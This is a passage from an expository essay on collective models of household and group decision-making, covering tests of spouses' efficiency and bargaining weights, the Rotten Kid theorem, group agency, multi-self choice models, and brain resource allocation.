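If we divide one factor's effect on a good by another's, the term for the good cancels, so the ratio must be the same for every good. Suppose that paying a state benefit to Mia instead of Leo moves $20 of spending power to her, and a new divorce law moves $40. The benefit then moves $6 of spending from tools to books, and the law moves $12. If the law's effect were twice the benefit's for books but three times the benefit's for tools, a single weight could not explain both changes.

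Bourguignon and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary: any demands that satisfy it could have come from an efficient couple, whatever goods the spouses share and however they feel about each other's consumption. The test requires at least two distribution factors because it checks whether their effects on demand are proportional. Where prices vary too, a distribution factor's effects on demand have to match the pattern of the Slutsky matrix's departure from symmetry. For example, the divorce law should shift spending between books and tools in the same proportions as a higher price for tools does through its effect on bargaining.

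### Canadian and British couples

In 1998, Martin Browning and Chiappori applied the Slutsky test separately to single people and couples in a series of Canadian expenditure surveys. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for single people. They then tested the couples' demands against the restrictions of the collective model, including the limit of one on the rank, and rejected none. The result for single people matters because a poor formula for demand or errors in the surveys would probably have produced asymmetry in their purchases too.

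A British reform in the late 1970s provides an unusually clean distribution factor. The government replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. By April 1979 the benefit was £4 a week for each child. Under the unitary model, it shouldn't matter which parent receives the money. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales studied family spending over this period in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (1997) and found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing. Comparisons between couples are often hard to interpret because a wife who earns more may also have different tastes, but the reform avoids this problem because the government made the change. A single change can show that the weight moved, but it can't test proportionality.

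Other studies have similar findings. Bourguignon and colleagues list a series of papers that all found that the division of income between spouses affects what they buy. American wives work less and husbands work more where the marriage market and divorce laws favour women. In South Africa, the effect of a pension on children's health depends on whether a man or a woman receives it. However, attempts to shift bargaining power by targeting payments at women have had mixed results in low- and middle-income countries, according to a review by Jayachandran and Voena (2025), *Women's Power in the Household*. Giving women more control over their own earnings has clearer benefits.

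### Whether the weights have a memory

These studies show that weights differ between circumstances but not how they change over time. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues, 2026) presents the most demanding test of this so far, comparing three kinds of couple. Under full commitment, the spouses fix their weights when they marry. Under no commitment, they bargain again each year. Under limited commitment, the weights persist until a spouse would otherwise leave, as in the partnership with a passing offer.

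A spouse with more weight gets more leisure. Holding the couple's income and wealth fixed, the three cases imply different changes in a spouse's working hours after an unexpected wage rise:

| Commitment | Partner's wage rises this year | Own wage rose last year |
|---|---|---|
| Full | no change | no change |
| None | works more | no change |
| Limited | works more | works less |

(A rise in one's own wage this year is no use for the test, because it also makes each hour of work pay more.)

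The data cover 39,804 households in 15 European countries between 2005 and 2019, all of them couples in which both partners work. Here are the p-values for five countries. A low value means that data like these would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true.

| Country | Full commitment | No commitment | Limited commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.686 |
| Italy | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.284 |
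| Spain | 0.066 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Greece | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| United Kingdom | 0.498 | 0.381 | 0.486 |

At the 10% level, the tests reject both full commitment and no commitment in 11 of the 15 countries. At the 5% level, they reject each in nine. They reject limited commitment only in Greece, and only at the 10% level. An earlier study by the same team, published in 2025, rejected full and no commitment in the United States but had no way to reject limited commitment directly.

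The high p-values in the last column support limited commitment less strongly than they appear to. If a couple's weights never moved, all the effects would be zero, which is on the boundary of what limited commitment allows. The test can therefore reject limited commitment only if some effects clearly have the wrong sign. None of the tests rejects its hypothesis in Britain, so British couples may well have fixed weights. Countries such as Austria and Italy provide better evidence for limited commitment, because last year's wages there clearly affect this year's hours, mostly in the predicted direction.

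The effects are also small. In most countries where the estimates have the predicted signs, a 10% change in last year's wage shifts the weights enough to change hours worked by at most about 1%, though in Italy and Luxembourg the effect can be three times as large. So for many purposes, a model with fixed weights would describe these couples tolerably well from one year to the next, even though their weights do change.

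Economists often assume that people keep the same tastes when they marry, so that they can infer what each spouse wants from single people's purchases. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests this by checking whether couples' choices could be efficient if each spouse had the tastes of some single person. The test allows for people with different tastes being more or less likely to marry. It rejects the assumption in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. This doesn't affect the Canadian result, which doesn't require single people and spouses to have the same tastes. But anyone who estimates a couple's weight from single people's tastes may mistake a change in tastes for a change in bargaining power.

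### Couples who waste what they could share

The collective model assumes that couples are efficient, but some clearly are not. In Burkina Faso, husbands and wives often farm separate plots. An efficient couple would farm similar plots equally intensively, because moving labour or fertilizer to the plot where it adds more gives them a larger harvest to divide as they like. Christopher Udry found in 1996 that households farmed the wives' plots much less intensively than similar plots belonging to the husbands, and he estimated that this misallocation reduced output by about 6%.

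There is also evidence of waste in richer countries. In *Efficiency in Household Decision-Making*, Choukhmane, Goodman and O'Dea use data on more than a million people in the United States to study how couples save for retirement. Many employers match their workers' savings, but at different rates, so a couple should save first in the account with the higher match rate. Many don't, and the losses are large and persistent. Inertia, automatic enrolment and rules of thumb don't explain the pattern, though a survey suggests financial mistakes are part of the reason.

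A couple can cooperate and still be inefficient. *Endogeneous Household Interaction*, a 2009 discussion paper, adds two kinds of constraint to the couple's problem. Each spouse must do at least as well as if they had never cooperated, and at least as well as by cheating once and losing the other's cooperation for good. Some couples then can't reach the Pareto frontier, because every efficient division would give at least one spouse a reason to cheat.

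### Can the data refute efficiency?

Studies of what couples buy, unlike those of farming, hardly ever reject efficiency. Couples may shop efficiently, or the tests may be too weak to detect when they don't. Agüero (2003), in *Are Intra-household Allocations Efficient?*, tested proportionality on 1,224 childless couples in Brazilian cities. The test statistic was 1.2, far below the 7.8 needed to reject efficiency. Agüero then simulated the same number of households, with and without violations of the proportionality condition. The test rejected the condition 3.8% of the time when it held and 4.2% of the time when one ratio was ten times the other, so it would rarely detect even a large violation. Agüero calls the simulations illustrative, not conclusive, but they are a good reason to discount the Brazilian result.

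A better test can change the result. Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix (2018), in *How falsifiable is collective rationality*, surveyed households in Burkina Faso and found that the standard procedure did not reject efficiency for monogamous couples. Their own procedure clearly rejected it for the same couples and for households with two wives. Penglase and Sözbir (2025), in *Are Households Pareto Efficient?*, studied households in Bangladesh whose members hold several jobs, a setting where they expected a test to have more power. They found evidence against the unitary model but couldn't reject efficiency. Efficiency can therefore be refuted, but a failure to reject it is weak evidence for it unless the test would have detected an inefficient couple.

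Even a powerful test can fail to distinguish households that cooperate from households that don't. *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models* (Lechene and Preston, 2000) models spouses who each spend their own income as they please, given what the other spends. Some purchases, such as heating, benefit both. If both spouses contribute to every shared good, and their tastes for shared goods are separable from their tastes for other goods, the departure from symmetry has rank at most two. A rank of two could therefore come from three people who cooperate or from two who don't. If the spouses have identical tastes, the rank is at most one, the same limit as for an efficient couple. For one common family of utility functions, there is no departure from symmetry, so the test can't distinguish two people who don't cooperate from a single consumer.

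Income pooling can mislead in the same way. In that model, small transfers of income between the spouses don't change what they buy, since the spouse who gains income contributes more to the shared goods and the other contributes less. *Engel curves of noncooperative households* proves that, without price changes, any spending pattern that non-cooperating spouses could produce could also come from an efficient couple. The proportionality test therefore can't detect a lack of cooperation.

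An alternative is to assume no formula for demand and test whether any pair of spouses with consistent preferences could have made the recorded purchases. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010), in *Revealed preference analysis of noncooperative household consumption*, derive the conditions that purchases must meet if spouses don't cooperate. They show that purchases can meet these conditions but fail those for efficient couples, or the reverse, so the data can favour either theory. In Russian data, both sets of conditions were about equally good at detecting random behaviour.

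### What the tests would miss in an arbiter

Suppose an arbiter takes over Mia and Leo's shopping for a fee. If it takes the fee in cash and divides the rest of their money efficiently, their purchases in a survey will look like those of an efficient couple with a smaller budget. Agüero makes a similar point about a spouse who secretly keeps part of his or her income. The couple can still pass the test by spending the remaining money efficiently, even though one of them doesn't know what the other has.

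If the arbiter instead takes its rent by buying things it likes, it acts as a third decider and can raise the rank to two. Even then, the rank doesn't measure the rent, because the tests detect changes in the weights and an arbiter can take a large rent without changing them. In the money case discussed earlier, every weight stays at 1, so the composite passes as one consumer while the arbiter keeps the entire gain.

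Hidden information can also add to the rank, through the multipliers on the incentive constraints. If the constraints don't involve prices, the chain rule applies as before, and every multiplier that shifts with prices can contribute another rank-one term. A couple who hide a lot from each other might therefore look like a household of three or four. An outsider who saw a high rank would need other evidence, such as how many people live there, to choose between these explanations.

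Apps and Rees (2008), in *Testing the Pareto Efficiency of Household Resource Allocations*, accept that Udry's households in Burkina Faso were inefficient but deny that this refutes a household welfare function that respects unanimity. The households may have reached a second-best optimum, the best allocation possible under further constraints such as hidden information. For example, a husband may keep the fertilizer for his own plot if he can't see how much of her crop his wife sells. An arbiter with the same information might do no better. Apps and Rees argue that economists could refute the welfare function only by showing that the allocation was not even second best. Records of plots and harvests alone may not be enough to show this, because they may not reveal what the spouses could hide from each other.

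Nearly all of these tests also concern purchases and working hours, not choices among lotteries. A couple could have a symmetric Slutsky matrix and still violate independence, for example by maximizing the product of the spouses' expected utilities. *Collective model under risk*, by Ma and Wang, provides a test of couples' choices under risk, but it assumes that each spouse satisfies expected utility and that the couple is efficient. A couple can pass this test without having an expected-utility function of its own.

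## Whose preferences the choices reveal

A utility function can fit everything a composite does without showing whose preferences it describes. People who disagree about this are often applying different tests. A party passes the representation test if its own utility function matches the one that fits the choices, up to scale and origin. It passes the dependence test if changing its utility, with everything else held fixed, changes the choice. It passes the welfare test if it is better off with what the composite chooses than with what the composite turns down.

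A party can pass the representation and welfare tests without having any influence. In the running example, the arbiter values a, b and c at 10, 4 and 0. Suppose the component valued them at 20, 8 and 0, and would get −1 by refusing. Its utility function would be twice the arbiter's, so whatever was best for the arbiter would also be best for the component. But if its tastes reversed, so that a was worth 0 to it and c was worth 20, the composite would still choose a, because the component would rather accept 0 than refuse and get −1.

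When the parties can pay each other, a component can influence the composite's choice without gaining from it. With the component's original values, c is worth 12 to it and the composite chooses c. If c were worth only 9 to the component, a would have the largest total surplus and the composite would choose a instead. The component ends up with 5 either way, because the arbiter adjusts the payment, so we can't infer from the choice of c over a that c is better for the component.

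It is better for the arbiter. After payments, c is worth 7 to it, a is worth 5 and b is worth 4. Adding the component's reservation level of 5 gives 12, 10 and 9, the total surplus from each option. However many components there are, total surplus equals the arbiter's payoff plus the sum of their reservation levels. The same function therefore describes both the gains to the whole group and the profit of the one party that keeps them. (If we leave out the payments, the arbiter fails the representation test, since it likes a best and c least.)

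The table applies the tests to the cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Whose function fits the choices? | Whose utility affects the choice? | Who is better off with the chosen option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack constraints | The arbiter's | The arbiter's, unless a component's changes enough to make it refuse | The arbiter |
| Transferable money | The arbiter's after payments, which is total surplus less a constant | Everyone's | The arbiter, after payments |
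| Binding participation constraints | The arbiter's among acceptable options, but nobody's over the full menu | Everyone's | The arbiter, among acceptable options |
| Hidden information | Nobody's | Everyone's, and the arbiter's beliefs matter too | Sometimes nobody |
| Weights that carry history | Nobody's, and it changes with the weights | Everyone's, and past outside offers matter too | The arbiter, but only for the plan as a whole |

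When the broker refuses a trade from which all three could gain, its choice makes sense only as part of its overall rule. Similarly, the arbiter in the partnership did well to promise a share of the pie at the start, even though it would rather keep the pie once the component's good offer has gone.

The dependence test can mislead when information or actions are hidden. Giving each driver on the bridge a bonus of 10 whenever the other gave way didn't change the mediator's plan, but changing what a driver gained by disobeying would have changed it. An experimenter who tried only the bonus would wrongly conclude that the drivers had no influence on the plan.

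Passing the dependence test is also weak evidence of ownership. A hiker's route depends on where the rivers are, but it reflects the hiker's preferences. A component that the arbiter merely has to keep from leaving affects the composite's choices in much the same way, by limiting the arbiter's options.

### The head of the family

In 1974 the economist Gary Becker argued that a family could have the utility function of its head, even if the head gave no orders. Bergstrom (2005) explains the reasoning in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*. The head cares about the other members and gives money to all of them, so the head's gifts determine how much each ends up with. If the head gives everyone more when the family is richer, even selfish children do best by maximizing the family's total income.

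Suppose a father earns $80,000 a year, his son $10,000 and his daughter $30,000. Each person's utility is the amount they have to spend, in thousands of dollars, and the father shares out the money to maximize the product of the three utilities. Everyone gets 40. The son can now do something that would cost him 5 and raise his sister's earnings by 11. He doesn't care about her, but the family's income would rise from 120 to 126 and his own share from 40 to 42, so he does it.

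The argument can fail if the children care about more than money. Suppose the daughter could quit her job and, with more free time, enjoy every dollar one and a half times as much. The family's income would fall to 90, and the father would still divide it equally. She would quit, because her share of 30 would give her a utility of 45, up from 40. But her father and brother would each drop from 40 to 30, and the product that the father cares about would fall from 64,000 to 40,500, so the family would no longer maximize his utility function.

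In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), Bergstrom found a condition on utility functions that is both necessary and sufficient for the kind of transferable utility the theorem needs. Each child's utility must have the form

u_i = A(a) × x_i + B_i(a),

where x_i is the child's spending and a is a list of what everyone in the family does. The family's actions can make money more enjoyable, but only by the same factor A for every child. They can also give each child a separate benefit or harm, B_i. What a child can't do is make it cheaper for the head to please that child than to please a sibling, as the daughter did by quitting.

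The theorem also fails if the children can choose between spending now and spending later, or if the family faces a yes-or-no decision such as whether to move. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) extends the theorem to some families that don't meet Bergstrom's condition, but only by assuming more about how the head weighs one child's utility against another's.

Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, argues that the head gets his way because of the rules of the game, and that caring about the others isn't enough. If the children act first and the head then decides what to give them, as in the example above, Becker's conclusions hold only in a narrow range of circumstances. If the head instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that he can't improve after a refusal, the conclusions hold much more widely, and he gets the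 outcome he likes best among those that keep the others in the family.

A selfish head who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers gives the others only their reservation levels of utility, the least they would accept, so Pollak's second game matches the arbiter's problem. The game supports Becker's claim that the family buys what a single consumer would, provided that the reservation levels stay fixed. If they change with prices or wages, the family's purchases may not fit any single preference ranking.

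Pollak doubts that one side can usually dictate terms when neither can easily replace the other. In experiments with take-it-or-leave-it offers, people often reject ungenerous offers even though they then get nothing, and proposers usually give away a substantial part of the money. A component that rejects ungenerous offers resembles the one that insisted on 40% of the largest gain the menu offered it. An arbiter that has to satisfy such demands still chooses in its own interest, but the composite's choices can form cycles.

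Even if Becker is right about the head of the family, the other members can pass the dependence test. Becker's head cares how happy his wife is by her own standards, so if she switches from tea to coffee, the family buys coffee. Pollak calls such preferences "deferential" and points out that Becker's assumptions leave out conflicts such as a father wanting his children to eat broccoli when they don't want to. Without these conflicts, it is hard to tell whether the head is imposing his own preferences or following theirs. Pollak suggests the term "quasi-dictator" for a head whose power is limited only by the others' ability to leave.

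### Families that agree

Paul Samuelson had already offered a different account in *Social Indifference Curves* (1956). According to Pollak, Samuelson was the first to point out that a household of several people makes the same purchases as a single consumer only under very restrictive assumptions. He was mainly interested in countries, whose purchases can look like one person's if the government maximizes a social welfare function by redistributing income whenever prices change. He noted that a family could do the same if its members agreed on how to balance their interests and kept moving money between them to fit the agreement.

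The function then belongs to the members jointly. In *Household consumption choices in the presence of several decision makers*, Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2005) describe it as a weighted sum of the members' utilities with fixed weights, and object that Samuelson doesn't explain how the members reach their agreement or why it lasts. A member with a good offer elsewhere may want to renegotiate. Evidence from the British child benefit is also hard to reconcile with weights the spouses fixed in advance.

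When people can pay each other, a consensus and a selfish arbiter can be impossible to tell apart by the outcomes they choose. If the parties in the running example agree to maximize the sum of their dollar values, they choose c, and so does the arbiter. The payments may still distinguish the two. Suppose that under the agreement the component pays 3 and keeps 9. If its reservation level rises from 5 to 6, the parties have no reason to change the payment, but an arbiter that was charging 7 has to cut its price to 6. An observer who wants to know whose preferences the function represents should therefore look at who gets the money and whether the payments change when someone receives a better offer.

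### Groups with minds of their own

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in a 2011 book that some groups are agents in their own right. As List summarizes their view in *Group agency and social ontology*, good social science often has to attribute beliefs and desires to groups as well as to individuals, but a group's agency still rests on what its members do and think.

Part of their case comes from a problem with voting. Suppose three directors will buy a rival firm only if the price is fair and its staff would stay. Ana thinks both conditions hold. Bo thinks only that the price is fair, and Cy only that the staff would stay.

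| | Is the price fair? | Would the staff stay? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bo | Yes | No | No |
| Cy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the purchase. To be consistent, the board must overrule a majority on at least one question. Its view on that question can't be a simple function of the directors' views on it, although it can still depend on their views on all three. List and Pettit conclude that a rational group may hold judgments that don't match its members' judgments question by question.

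One could object that a board with inconsistent majorities may have no view on the matter. Still, the example makes it less strange that a function could depend entirely on the members without matching any member's own. The broker's composite acts on such a function when it treats each trade as though it cost half a unit.

That composite is nevertheless a poor candidate for a group agent. The apparent cost changes with the broker's beliefs, and would disappear if the broker could see both values. A new broker with different aims would soon change the composite's choices. A long-lived company is a more plausible candidate, because its charter, budget and internal rules can keep its choices similar even after all its directors have changed. One test is to replace the arbiter and see whether the choices stay the same. If they do, they probably don't express the original arbiter's personal preferences.

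Consistency alone isn't enough to identify a group agent. Peters and Wakker suggest that when John Nash required bargainers to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, he may have had a similar idea, that two bargainers can count as one decision unit. But a composite with a fixed reservation level meets the same condition simply because its arbiter has a stable problem to solve.

### Rankings that belong to no one

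On another view, a revealed ranking only summarizes choices, so we don't need to decide whose ranking it is. In 1993, Amartya Sen described a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Judged by size alone, these choices are inconsistent. Like those of the dinner guest who declined the last apple, they make sense once we know the motive, which here is to avoid seeming greedy. Sen argued that we should correct a description of the options that leaves out people's motives, whether or not the choices look consistent, so a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee that we have found the reasons behind it.

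The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the related point that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so we can't infer what someone wants without knowing something about their beliefs. This is a serious difficulty with the broker, whose beliefs about possible buyers look to an outsider like a dislike of trade.

This position seems right about the broker's apparent cost, which is useful for predicting trades even though nobody pays it. It is less convincing when the constraints are slack, because the arbiter then actually compares the options by its own utility function, and the composite's choices follow from that comparison. Calling the ranking a mere summary leaves out the arbiter's motives, which help us predict what the composite would do with new options.

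The question also matters for policy. A government that treats the composite's ranking as a measure of welfare will conclude that banning option c would hurt both the component and the arbiter. But in the money case, the composite would switch to a, the arbiter would lose 2, and the component would still have 5.

### Enough selves can fit anything

It is difficult to infer the preferences of the parties inside a composite agent from its inconsistent choices, as Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) show in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They explain a set of choices with several rankings and require only that each choice be the best on its menu according to at least one of them. With N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any set of choices.

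The proof starts with an option b that the chooser doesn't take from the full menu. Every other option gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the chooser takes an option other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the chooser takes b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and in the ranking that puts the missing option first, b is the highest-ranked option on the menu.

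Consider the composite whose component insisted on 40% of its largest possible gain. It chose x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z}, and y when all three were available. Two rankings explain all of this:

- y, then x, then z
- z, then x, then y

The composite does contain two parties, but these rankings aren't theirs. The arbiter ranks the options x, y, z, and the component ranks them z, y, x. The method could not have found those rankings, because neither party likes y best and the composite chose y from the full menu as a compromise. Kalai and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a voter who always picks the median candidate. Their method needs nearly as many rankings as there are candidates to explain the voter's choices, although two opposed aims that the voter tries to balance might explain them better.

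Choices that reveal two different rankings needn't come from two parties, either. In a well-known example, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak if it also lists frog's legs. One person can easily have both rankings, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs probably cooks steak well.

A small number of rankings can still be informative. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that can be explained by fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. If two rankings explained every choice among thirty options, that would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. The rankings might not be anyone's preferences, but we would have learned that the choices follow a simple pattern.

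Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even a researcher who knows the exact rule for combining the selves' preferences typically can't refute the model without a limit on the number of selves. The number of selves that is sure to be enough to explain the choices grows in proportion to the number of times those choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), shows that under one further assumption the model generally needs at most five "reasons" for every "mistake".

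These results apply to rules that can combine the selves differently on different menus. A fixed weighted sum of any number of utilities is still one utility function, so adding selves to it would not help explain any violation. The theory is flexible because the weights can shift, and it therefore needs independent evidence about who the parties are.

Ambrus and Rozen therefore stress the need for reliable information about the number of selves. Such information is easier to get for a family than for a mind. Dauphin and El Lahga's team studied British couples with one child over 16 and rejected the models with one or two decision makers, but not the model with three. Their result is persuasive partly because a survey can confirm that three people live in each household.

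### Looking inside the composite

Seeing how a composite reaches its decisions helps to identify its arbiter. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) applies mechanism design to the brain, whose inner workings researchers can partly observe. In the model, the brain does three tasks at once, such as lifting an object while reading and listening. A separate system carries out each task and performs worse if it gets fewer processing resources than the task needs. A central system divides a fixed amount of resources among the three to maximize the sum of their performances. It knows how much the motor task needs, but only the other two systems know how much their own tasks need.

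The centre can't reward the systems for being honest, so the best it can do is cap the resources each one gets. Each cognitive system gets everything it asks for up to its cap. The more one system needs, the lower the cap on the other, until the first reaches a limit of its own. Neither system needs information about the other, because each can draw resources until it has enough or the centre stops supplying them.

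Suppose there is one unit of resources and the motor task could use all of it. Each of the two cognitive tasks has a need that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the loss from a shortfall is the shortfall squared, and all three tasks count equally. The formulas then guarantee each cognitive system 1/5 of a unit, and allow it up to 1/3 if the other needs nothing. Here is what each gets when both have the same needs.

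| Each cognitive task needs | Each gets if the centre knows this | Each gets if the centre doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the centre knows what each task needs, it spreads the shortage evenly, so even easy tasks suffer a little. If it doesn't, people do easy tasks perfectly and hard tasks worse than they would if it knew. An experimenter can therefore look for signs of hidden information in the pattern of mistakes.

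Changes over time provide another clue. If the centre learns what each task needed only after the task is done, a run of hard listening tasks leads it to expect more of them and raise the cap for listening. Alonso and colleagues use this to explain why people perform badly for a while after the difficult task and the easy task swap places. A centre that always knew the current needs would have no reason to consider past ones. The division depends on history, as it does in the partnership, but because of what the centre has learned rather than because of a promise.

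We may be able to use the model to count the components. Separate systems for reading and listening can leave one task short of resources while the other gets all it needs. A single system shares its resources between the two tasks, so either both fall short or neither does.

There is some physical evidence for a centre. In several brain-imaging studies, parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, became more active when people did two tasks at once than when they did one task or did the two in turn. People with damage in part of this region have trouble switching between the features they are told to attend to, and temporarily disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes dividing attention harder. The evidence from damage and disruption is more useful because a region could be active without controlling anything. Alonso and colleagues accept that the centre's location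 and exact role remain uncertain, and say that a different system or process could play its part in their theory.

For a firm or a family, the corresponding evidence is easier to collect. An investigator can find out who receives the reports, who makes the final offer, and what happens when that person is ill or leaves. Accounts can show who keeps the gains. A person is very likely the arbiter if they receive everyone's reports, the decisions change when they are replaced, and they keep whatever doesn't have to be paid to the others.

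Finding the arbiter may not settle whose aims it serves. In the brain model, each task has a weight that measures how much its performance counts. Alonso and colleagues say that this weight could reflect the centre's own objective or a reward that someone outside has attached to the task. Suppose an experimenter pays people to listen well, and the centre gives listening more resources. The centre still divides the resources, but its priorities now come partly from the experimenter.
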